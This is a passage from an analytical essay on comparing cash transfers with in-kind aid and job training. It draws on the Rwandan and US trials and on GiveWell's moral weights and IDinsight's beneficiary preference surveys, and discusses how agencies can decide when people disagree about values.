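Suppose the agency gives some families the parcel and others cash, and measures how they are doing six months later. If the parcel families do at least as well on every outcome and better on some, nobody has to decide which outcome matters most. But if the parcel families have healthier children and the cash families owe less rent, the agency cannot rank the two programmes until somebody decides how to weigh children's health against rent debt.

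In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a review of American experiments with regular cash payments, Landry (2024) thinks a drug is easier to evaluate than a guaranteed income, because the case for a guaranteed income depends on values as well as effects. This contrast holds for a vaccine with no side effects, but not for a cancer drug that adds three months to patients' lives and makes them feel sick throughout. Two patients could accept the same trial results for the cancer drug and reasonably make different choices about taking it.

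### The break-even price

Imagine two programmes that cost the same. Programme A prevents ten cases of stunting (children growing up much too short for their age) and adds $20,000 to what families consume. Programme B prevents four cases and adds $80,000. If preventing one case is worth *w* dollars of consumption, A is better when

10*w* + 20,000 > 4*w* + 80,000,

which simplifies to *w* > 10,000. A prevents six more cases, B adds $60,000 more consumption, and $60,000 divided by six is $10,000 a case.

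One member of the agency's board thinks preventing a case is worth $15,000, and another thinks it is worth $50,000. These are the totals by each member's valuation:

| | At $15,000 a case | At $50,000 a case |
|---|---|---|
| A | $170,000 | $520,000 |
| B, if it prevents 4 cases | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| B, if it prevents 7 cases | $185,000 | $430,000 |

At first both members choose A, so the board can fund it without discussing whose figure is right. Then a better study finds that B prevents seven cases, not four. A now prevents three more cases than B, and the break-even price rises to $20,000. The first member switches to B and the second does not. Their values haven't changed and they both believe the new study, but the break-even price, which was below both of their figures, is now between them.

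Each member can also work out in advance what result would change her mind. The first would switch if B prevented more than six cases, and the second only if it prevented nearly nine. Before paying for another study of B, the board should ask whether the study could plausibly produce either result.

The same reasoning applies to the household in the imaginary trial from the section on standards. The parcel spared the youngest child three days of illness a year, but it was worth $20 a month less to the parents than cash. That is $240 a year, so the parcel is better only if sparing her a day of illness is worth more than $80. Before making this comparison, the official should find out whether the parents had already considered the child's health when they valued the parcel at $130. If they had, adding the three days would count them twice.

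### A nutrition programme and its cost in cash

McIntosh and Zeitlin (2024), in *Cash Versus Kind*, ran a comparison of this kind in 248 Rwandan villages. Some villages received a child nutrition programme, funded by the American aid agency USAID, that also covered water, sanitation and hygiene. Others received cash from the charity GiveDirectly, and a third group received neither. The researchers randomly varied the size of the cash transfers so that they could estimate the effect of cash at exactly the programme's cost of $124 per eligible household. They also tested a larger transfer that cost $517.

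After about a year, neither the programme nor cash of equal cost had improved the main child outcomes, but the cash had raised household consumption more than the programme had. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Benchmarking a WASH and Nutrition Program to Cash in Rwanda*, the programme also improved none of the other main outcomes, which included dietary diversity, anaemia and household wealth. It raised savings, a secondary outcome. The larger transfer raised consumption and investment substantially, and modestly improved diets and children's growth.

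An earlier version of the paper, *Cash versus Kind* (2021), compares cash with the nutrition programme at equal cost. Cash leads to $28.32 more monthly consumption and $8.35 less debt, but $18.70 less savings. A donor who values a dollar of debt repaid as much as a dollar of consumption would have to value a dollar of savings at about $1.96 to prefer the nutrition programme, even if the extra consumption lasted only a month. If it lasted a year, she would have to value a dollar of savings at more than $18. The estimates are uncertain, so these figures are rough, but few people are likely to value savings anywhere near $18.

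This comparison is less helpful to a donor who cares only about children's growth. If the two options do equally little for growth, it makes no difference how highly she values it. She might still worry that the trial missed a small effect, which could determine her choice if she values growth highly enough. A longer or larger study would help her more than further argument about savings.

With $51,700, an agency could give the large transfer to 100 households or the small one to about 417. The large transfer did more for children, but someone who thinks every poor household has an equal claim to some help may still prefer the small one because it reaches about 317 more households.

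*Cash versus Kind* also examined whether the same households gained on every outcome. A household cannot both receive a transfer and go without, so researchers have to estimate its gain by comparing similar households. The estimated gains on different outcomes were only weakly correlated, so the households gaining most in consumption were often not the ones gaining most on another measure. An agency that wants to send cash to the households that would benefit most therefore has to decide which outcomes matter most before it can select them.

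### Training for people who had asked for it

*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2020) reports a companion trial that compared job training with cash. The trial enrolled 1,848 poor, underemployed Rwandans aged 16 to 30 who had signed up for the training. Public lotteries assigned them to training, cash, both, a larger cash grant or nothing.

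The training cost less than planned, at $332 for each person assigned to it. The researchers again used the different sizes of grant to estimate the effect of cash that cost the same, of which about $255 would have reached the recipient. These were the results 18 months after the first survey:

| Outcome | Did training raise it? | Which did more at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | No | Cash |
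| Participants' own consumption | No | Cash |
| Productive assets | Yes | Cash |
| Subjective well-being | Yes | Cash |
| Business knowledge | Yes | Training |
| Share in employment | No | Neither |

The well-being measure came from questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Cash therefore did better whether people judge a programme by what its recipients earn or by how recipients feel. Only someone who put a great deal of weight on business knowledge would prefer the training on these results.

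Most people who value business knowledge probably do so because they expect it to raise earnings later. That forecast would prove right if training overtook cash on income after three years, when McIntosh and Zeitlin planned another survey. A supporter of training could also point out that the employment figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. Cash tended to move people from wage labour into self-employment, while training moved them into wage jobs off the farm. An official who thinks wage work is safer than self-employment could prefer training for that reason, though the recipients might not agree.

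The participants signed up for a training programme, which shows that they wanted training, but they may still have preferred $255.

### Working less

The clearest example of one result with two opposite readings comes from a US trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The trial included 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

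The estimates have grown since the first version of the paper. In the July 2024 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), the estimated falls were $1,500 in recipients' annual income, excluding the transfers, and 2.0 percentage points in labour market participation. In the January 2026 revision, they are $1,800 and 4.1 points. The 4.1-point estimate combines survey answers, which alone show a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to state agencies, which show a fall of 6.6. The employers' reports omit some contract and gig work, which may explain part of the gap.

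Recipients worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar of transfer, the household's other income was about 28 cents lower. Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare. Their jobs were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

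"Worked less" here means less than the comparison group, not less than before. *Key Findings*, from OpenResearch, which led the study, reports that recipients' average individual income, excluding the transfers, rose from $21,355 at enrolment to $36,278 in the third year. In the comparison group it rose from $21,217 to $38,167. With the transfers included, recipients' households had $57,710 in the third year and comparison households had $51,570.

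A critic can describe this as people giving up paid work without producing anything else of value. OpenResearch says recipients have "increased agency to work fewer hours". Vivalt and colleagues write that their results support both sides of the debate, and they ask policymakers to remember that recipients' own choices showed how much they value time away from work.

The critic needs to say who bears the cost of the fall in work. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that it reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents for each dollar transferred. Most of the lost earnings would have gone to the recipients, who seem to have preferred the time to the money. The critic may predict that they will regret this when the payments stop and they have less experience to offer an employer, but the early evidence is inconclusive. Employers' reports show that recipients still worked and earned less than the comparison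 group after the programme ended, but the gap had narrowed and could have been due to chance.

Or she may think that work is good for people whether or not they want it, or that people who take public money owe some work in return. The tax figures are not evidence for or against either view. The second is about what recipients owe, not their welfare, so she could hold it while accepting that the extra leisure did them good.

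The defender has a difficulty too, because recipients' choices do not prove that the money made them happier. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second and third. If welfare means getting what one wants, they were better off throughout, because they had more money and chose more free time. If it means feeling happier or more satisfied, the trial found no lasting gain.

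The recipients did not all agree with the defender about work, either. A companion paper to the study found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society, and even as a condition for receiving government aid. The economist Sarah Miller, who worked on the study, lists the paper on a page headed *New Research*.

Other results are ambiguous because nobody knows what caused them. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the comparison group, where 31% did. They may have used the money to see doctors who diagnosed existing problems, or people who were working less may have become more inclined to describe themselves as disabled. Parents who received the money supervised their children more closely and reported more developmental difficulties, perhaps only because they noticed more. Medical records or teachers'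 reports could help settle these questions, but not whether an hour of leisure is good or bad, because people who disagree about that already agree on what happened.

### Ten outcomes out of thirteen

Overall, the evidence from poorer countries is more favourable to cash. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes. The evidence covers 34 countries, according to Ideas for India's *What broad lessons have we learned from 115 studies on unconditional cash transfers*. The 2026 version of the paper reports strong, positive average effects on ten of 13 outcomes: total consumption, food consumption, income, labour supply, school enrolment, food security, psychological well-being, total assets, financial assets and children's height for their age.

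This is good evidence against the claim that poor people generally waste cash, and it covers many of the outcomes that people with different theories of welfare value. It cannot show that cash is better than a nutrition programme or a clinic, because a programme can improve ten outcomes and still do less good than the alternative. The count of ten also gives each outcome equal weight, although some overlap, since total consumption includes food consumption and total assets include financial assets. A donor who cares mainly about children's height can look up the size of that effect and its cost, and ignore most of the others.

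Labour supply appears on the list as a positive effect because recipients worked more. Anyone who welcomed the Americans' extra leisure has reason to ask whether this is good news. If a mother buys a sewing machine with the cash and chooses to spend her evenings earning money with it, her longer hours are as much a choice as the Americans' shorter ones. A reader who respects both choices can be pleased with both results, but a reader who counts every hour of work, or every hour of leisure, as a gain has to call one of the results a loss.

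### What a summary can hide

If a trial measures enough outcomes, almost any programme will appear to have succeeded at something. Even if a programme has no effect on 20 outcomes, on average one will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. If USAID had announced that its nutrition programme succeeded because savings rose, it would have been treating a secondary outcome as the main one after seeing the results. Readers can check for this by comparing a published paper with the plan its researchers registered before they had the data.

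Registration has a drawback, though. The 2.5-hour weekly fall in the combined working hours of American recipients and their partners was one of the study's clearer results on an ordinary significance test. But Vivalt and colleagues had not specified it in advance, and it did not remain significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. A reader who skips results that fail the correction would miss one that matters a great deal to critics of the programme.

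Researchers often reduce a long list of outcomes to a single index. They usually divide each effect by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people, and take the average. They also reverse some outcomes so that a higher number always means an improvement. Vivalt and colleagues did this for sets of related measures, such as those of job quality, but did not combine hours worked with household spending. Suppose somebody else did, using their estimates that recipients spent $284 a month more and worked 1.29 hours a week less:

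| | Effect on spending | Effect on hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work counts as a loss | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| Less work counts as a gain | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The second index is about two and a half times as large as the first, though both use the same data. The equal weights also imply that an hour of work a week matters as much as $94 of spending a month. That figure comes only from how much spending and hours varied in the comparison group. In a town where everybody worked similar hours, the same formula would make each hour worth more, even if people there valued their time the same. *Cash versus Kind* also uses an equal-weight index. Anybody who relies on one should work out a few of these implied trade-offs and ask whether the recipients, or the donors, would accept them.

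An average over time also needs weights. For their online surveys, Vivalt and colleagues weighted the first year at 20%, the second at 30% and the third at 50%. They fixed these weights in advance and had good reasons for them, including that the pandemic made the first year unusual. But the first year, which gets the least weight, was also the only one in which recipients felt better. Someone who thinks a happier year is worth having even if it doesn't last would weight the three years equally. Neither weighting is a mistake, and readers can choose between them because the paper also reports each year separately.

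Averages across trials can mislead when the trials differ in size. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (2026) reports that 30 randomised American pilots raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which seems to contradict the fall of 4.1 points that Vivalt and colleagues found. But a simple average counts a pilot with 50 recipients as heavily as one with 1,000, even though small pilots give less reliable estimates. The review therefore also includes a separate analysis of the four pilots with at least 500 recipients.

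Whether a programme "works", perhaps the most common summary of a trial, depends on the aim and the comparison. The Rwandan job training taught young people about business and doubled their average savings, so it worked if those were the aims. But it did not raise their incomes within 18 months, and on most outcomes it did less than giving them its cost in cash. An official who hears that food parcels work should also ask whether they were compared with cash or with nothing.

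## Deciding when disagreement about values remains

If the official and the parents still disagree after reading the trial results, the agency has to decide what to send the family anyway. GiveWell, the charity evaluator discussed earlier, has the same problem when it chooses between saving lives and raising incomes. It publishes the numbers it assigns to its value judgements, so we can see what it did when people disagreed about those numbers.

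### How much is preventing a death worth?

GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit and gives other outcomes a moral weight in those units. If preventing a death has a weight of 100, it counts as much as doubling the consumption of 100 people for a year. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. At a weight of 100, the malaria programme is worth 200 units and the cash 15, counting only the cash's direct effects. On the same basis, the cash would do more good only if preventing a death had a weight below 7.5.

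The weight matters more when two programmes are closer. If a job scheme could double the consumption of 150 people for the same $10,000, it would rank above the malaria programme at a weight of 48 and below it at 100. GiveWell used both weights for young children within a few months of each other in 2019.

In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave such judgements to donors (GiveWell, 2025). By 2017 it was inviting all its staff to choose their own weights and using the median. Some staff thought about the grief a death causes, or about how a child gradually becomes a person. Others consulted philosophers or looked up what governments assume. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights shifted as colleagues joined and left. By 2019 the staff's answers implied a weight of about 48 for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone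 older.

### What the survey asked

In March 2019, GiveWell gave the research organisation IDinsight $474,374 to find out what poor people themselves thought. Pilots in Kenya had already shown that the answers depended heavily on how interviewers framed the questions, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019). IDinsight used the methods that had worked best to interview about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya. The main results come from 1,820 of them, who lived on about $300 a year.

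GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two kinds of question. In the first, the interviewer told respondents about a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, then asked how much they would pay, in small instalments, for a medicine or vaccine that would reduce this to 15. They answered for themselves or for one of their children. The average answer for a child under five was $204. At that rate, the parents of 1,000 children would pay $204,000 to prevent five deaths, or about $41,000 per death. Doubling a typical cash recipient's consumption for a year costs about $286, so preventing one death was worth about 143 doublings.

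In the second kind of question, respondents decided how to spend money for their community. For example, one programme would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while a second would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. If a respondent kept choosing to save the extra child, the interviewer raised the number of families in the second programme, eventually to 10,000.

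| Source of the weights | Death of a child under five | Death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell in 2025, for deaths from malaria | 116 | 73 |

By both methods, respondents valued saving lives more than GiveWell's staff had assumed. They also put young children first, while the staff had put older people first.

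The figure of 318 is much less certain than it looks. About 38% of respondents chose the extra child's life even over $10 million in cash transfers, and 8% always chose the cash. The other 54% switched to the cash as the amount rose. About half of them did so at $30,000 or less, which implies a weight of no more than about 105. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52% of respondents in Ghana never switched to the cash, compared with 24% in Kenya. Converted the same way, the estimates give weights of about 700 for Ghana and 50 for Kenya, and each has a margin of error larger than the estimate itself.

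Some people who never switched said that life was sacred and nobody could compare it to cash. But Redfern and colleagues found that others doubted the cash would reach families or that families would use it well. Those people may not have valued life more highly than the people who switched. An interviewer could separate the two groups by asking them to suppose that every family received the money and spent it on food and school fees.

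### Why GiveWell held back

GiveWell more than doubled its weight for young children, to 100, and raised its weight for everyone else to the same figure. It chose round numbers to show its uncertainty. The new weight for young children was a little over halfway from the staff's weight to the survey's lower estimate, and about a fifth of the way to the higher one. GiveWell said that other arguments for giving more weight to health also influenced the change.

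It had good reasons to doubt the answers about medicine. Only 34% of respondents knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 2 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. Researchers work out the value of a life by dividing the payment by the reduction in risk, so the same people would appear to value a life about one-fifteenth as much if asked about the more effective vaccine. People in rich countries also struggle with small risks, so the problem lies more with the method than with these respondents.

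Respondents may also have wanted to avoid seeming callous. GiveWell pointed out that poor people often pay little for preventive medicine, which is hard to reconcile with the respondents' answers. But people who doubt that a medicine works will not pay much for it, however much they value their lives.

Another of GiveWell's reasons is weaker. In an internal document that it later published, GiveWell (2020) called the refusal to trade a life for $10 million "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence to support it". It reasoned that if the respondents were right, the governments of poor countries ought to be acting very differently. That may be true, but a government's budget is not strong evidence of what its poorest citizens value. Someone who thinks governments neglect poor people's lives would expect government spending to conflict with the respondents' answers.

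### Donors and the critics

GiveWell still needed separate weights for different ages, because many of its programmes save newborns. It could not take them from the survey, which had not covered newborns. The survey's detailed results also showed children of seven and eight valued far more highly than children of six or nine, probably by chance. So in 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they would choose between saving people of different ages, and gave their answers 60% of the weight. Another 10% went to one employee's weights, which were close to the staff median. The remaining 30% went to the years of life lost with each death, a measure used partly as a stand-in for the survey.

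The current weights follow this curve, starting at 84 for a newborn, peaking at 134 for children aged five to nine, and falling to 86 at age 40 and 12 after age 80. GiveWell describes the approach as a set of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale.

Critics cite the 60% and the 10% to argue that wealthy donors and GiveWell's own staff still make most of the judgements, and that GiveWell's supporters are wrong to use the survey as a defence against accusations that it imposes Western values. The percentages are a poor basis for this complaint, because they apply only to the comparison between ages. Nobody asked the donors to compare deaths with income, and the ratio of about 100 to 1 dates from the change that followed the survey. But the critics are right that GiveWell stopped well short of what respondents said. It also replaced their views about age with a proxy, when it could have paid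 for a better survey.

It is also unclear how much money the survey redirected. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with leading GiveWell to give more to health charities, and suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. But GiveWell was IDinsight's client, and the survey was IDinsight's own work. GiveWell reported at the time that the new weights had no major effect on how it divided its money in 2019.

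### Another survey and a separate budget

In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review research on people's real-life choices and to test new survey methods, this time also covering illness and contraception. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) estimates a 70% chance that GiveWell would fund a full survey afterwards and, if it did, a 15% chance that the results would change its ratio for young children, then 116 to 1, by more than half. This implies roughly a one in ten chance of a large change. The grant may still be worthwhile, since it cost less than a thousandth of the $397 million that GiveWell directed to programmes in 2024.

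To get more considered answers in Kenya and India, IDinsight had interviewers ask respondents to explain the question back, give them time to think, or offer rewards designed to encourage honesty. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, none of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents again said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child's life. When the choice was between cash and access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to name a number. IDinsight recommended going back to the 2019 questions about paying for medicine.

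IDinsight says the similar results in Kenya increased confidence in that method. The similarity does make it less likely that the 2019 answers were a fluke. But the results would also match if people misunderstood small risks in the same way both times, or gave the answer that sounded kindest.

GiveWell's next change went in the opposite direction from the survey. In September 2025, it announced a separate budget of up to $10 million for programmes that raise incomes (GiveWell, 2025). It would keep its standard weights but assess this budget as though saving a life were worth only about 50 doublings. It explained that some donors, staff and people affected by its programmes care more about income than its standard weights imply. In its simplified example, a programme that raises incomes and was rated six times as good as cash would now be rated at 12 times. A life-saving programme rated at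 ten times would also rise to 12, because children who survive in better health tend to earn more later.

In the GiveWell podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld said that these are philosophical questions without clear true answers, and that GiveWell has no special advantage in answering them. A new $10 million budget lets GiveWell support programmes for donors whose moral views differ from its own. This is a small concession, since the budget is less than 3% of what GiveWell gave in 2024, and GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

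### Whose preferences, and about what?

GiveWell never fully explained why recipients' answers should affect its weights. "Beneficiary preferences", an essay on the blog Vacchablogga, distinguishes three ways the answers could affect the weights, each of which needs a different justification.

*Different weights for each person.* If Abena cares most about living a long time and Kofi cares most about his income, an agency could use each person's own weights to judge what it does for them. This makes sense if welfare consists in getting what one wants. But a child under five has no views on how to weigh these things, and an adult's views can be a poor guide to her own good. The essay describes someone whose fear of death is so irrational that he would prefer one more second of life to any amount of happiness. A person's preferences may not determine how much an extra year of life is worth,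 even if they determine what makes each year go well.

*Different weights for each community.* An agency could use Ghanaian answers in Ghana and Kenyan answers in Kenya. On the 2019 estimates, it would then count preventing a child's death as worth about 14 times as much in Ghana as in Kenya. It is hard to see why the opinions of a child's neighbours should determine how bad it is for the child to die, a point raised in the essay. A better defence is that people have some right to set priorities for programmes in their own community, even if they judge badly. But then private interviews with strangers are an odd way to consult them. A public meeting, where people could hear each other's reasons, would be closer to a community decision, and IDinsight now suggests trying group discussions.

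GiveWell uses one set of weights for everybody. If there is a correct set of weights, people's preferences might be evidence of it, but we would need some reason to think they are good judges. Poor people know better than donors what a doubled income would do for them, but it is less clear that they know better how much that matters compared with a child's life. If there is no correct set, GiveWell has to explain why it uses one average for everyone instead of letting each person or community have its own weights.

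The two kinds of survey question also measure different things. When a woman says what she would pay for medicine, she is saying how much she wants to reduce her own risk. When she chooses between programmes for her village, she is giving a moral opinion about whom to help. She might pay very little to protect herself and still believe that a charity should put saving children first.

The answers suggest that people do separate the two. In the questions about medicine, respondents valued a young child's life about 1.1 times as much as the life of an adult under 40. In the questions about programmes, they valued it about nine times as much, and they put so little weight on people over 40 that the estimated value of saving them was negative. Redfern and colleagues do not take the negative value literally, because nobody they interviewed said that saving an older person was bad. The gap between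 1.1 and nine may also have other causes. For example, some parents said they would pay less for a child's medicine because it is usually cheaper.

Pragmatic subjectivism, which defers to people's own ideas of what is good for them, supports using the first kind of answer but doesn't address the second. A donor who uses the second kind is deferring to recipients' moral views. That may be reasonable, but she should ask herself whether she would still defer if most recipients thought boys' lives mattered more than girls'.

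### Averages, votes and other rules

Suppose an agency's three board members have to choose between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A would prevent one death, and Programme B would double the consumption of 100 people for a year.

| | Weight for preventing a death | Value of A | Value of B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 50 | 50 | 100 | B |
| Second member | 80 | 80 | 100 | B |
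| Third member | 320 | 320 | 100 | A |
| Average of the three | 150 | 150 | 100 | A |

If they vote, B wins by two to one. If they average their weights, they fund A.

*Averaging* takes account of how strongly members feel, so it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the third member had said 120 instead of 320, the average would have been 83 and B would have won. If a member says that no amount of income is worth a life, the average becomes infinite whatever her colleagues say.

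The result can even depend on the units. Suppose the members had been asked what fraction of a death prevented one doubling is worth. Their answers would be 1/50, 1/80 and 1/320, which average about 1/84. B's 100 doublings would then be worth about 1.2 deaths prevented, so averaging would favour B even though no member had changed her mind. The board could avoid this by multiplying the three weights together and taking the cube root, which gives about 109 and favours A whichever way the question is asked. The board would still have no answer to the member who refuses to name a number.

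*Voting* stops one member from deciding the matter by naming a huge figure, but it ignores how much people gain or lose. If 60 families would each be $5 better off with cash and 40 would each be $30 worse off, a majority vote would choose cash, and the families would together be $900 worse off. Small children can't vote. With three or more options, there may be no stable winner, since different majorities can prefer cash to vouchers, vouchers to food, and food to cash.

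*Adopting the recipients' weights* lets people who know what poverty is like decide. But recipients disagree with each other, as the Ghanaian and Kenyan answers show, so the agency still has to average their weights or count their votes, and it also has to decide which question to ask them. And if some recipients reject cash because they expect officials to steal it, adopting their weights bases a permanent rule on a mistaken or outdated belief.

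The board could instead fund *only what every reasonable weighting supports*. This rule works well for the choice between preventing two deaths and doubling 15 people's consumption, because preventing the deaths comes out ahead under GiveWell's old weights, its new ones and the survey's. GiveWell used the same approach in 2019, when it tried quite different weights and found that its planned grants hardly changed. The rule gives no answer when the break-even weight falls between two reasonable weights, as it does for A and B. People can also disagree about which weights are reasonable. If the views of the 38% who always chose to save a life and the 8% who always chose cash both count as reasonable, the rule can never choose between saving lives and giving cash.

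*Letting each recipient choose* is the best option for many disputes about the form of aid, including the one about the parcel. If the agency can offer each family either food or cash, it does not need to know which is better in general. But it would have to run two systems, might lose its bulk discount on food, and would still have to decide how much cash to offer in place of the parcel.

Recipient choice cannot settle how much to spend on preventing deaths, because nobody knows in advance which child a net will save, and a village can't spend the same money on a clinic for the families who want one and on cash for the rest. GiveWell lets donors enter their own weights in an online tool and see how its top charities compare, but recipients still get whatever the donors prefer.

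The board could also divide the money, as GiveWell did with its separate budget. Suppose it can afford two programmes and funds one of each. This achieves 150 of a possible 200 units by the first member's weights, and 420 of a possible 640 by the third member's. Each thinks the agency could have done better, but neither sees all the money go to the programme she thinks is worse.

The board should choose both its standard of benefit and its decision rule before it sees the results. Otherwise members can argue for whichever rule favours the option they want, such as an average for A or a vote for B.

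### Agreeing on what to do

Sometimes people can agree on what to do without settling any of this. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how lawyers and judges often agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it without agreeing on the deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, points out that people can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about specifics. They may all endorse freedom of speech when they write a constitution, and disagree later about what it protects.

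Agreement on a specific action is usually more useful to an agency than agreement on a general value. Everyone in the dispute about the parcel may already agree that the household's welfare matters, but that does not tell anyone what to deliver. Suppose a blood test shows that the youngest child is anaemic, and the official proposes the mix suggested earlier, $20 worth of fortified milk and $130 in cash. The official likes this plan because she thinks health is good for a child whatever anybody wants. The mother likes it because she values looking after her children most. The father would have bought some milk anyway, and mainly wants to keep control of the rest of the money. A donor likes knowing that she is paying for milk. They can all accept the plan, and even agree on one narrow reason for it, that the child needs iron, without discussing what welfare is.

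Sunstein hopes for this kind of agreement on his presumption in favour of people's own informed choices. A hedonist may accept the presumption because people usually know what they enjoy, and someone who believes in an objective list may accept it because autonomy is on her list.

Agreements like this may not last when the facts change. If the child's next blood test is normal, the official will see less reason to send milk, but the donor may want to continue. They will then discover they agreed for different reasons, and will have to negotiate again. This is manageable for one family, but an organisation that makes hundreds of grants cannot negotiate each one from the beginning. That is why GiveWell uses fixed weights even though it is dissatisfied with them.

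People can also agree because the person who would have objected was not there. If the official and the donor settle on the milk without asking the parents, the agreement includes only the people who already wanted to restrict the cash. The agency should put the plan to the parents before it orders anything, and say when it will test the child again.
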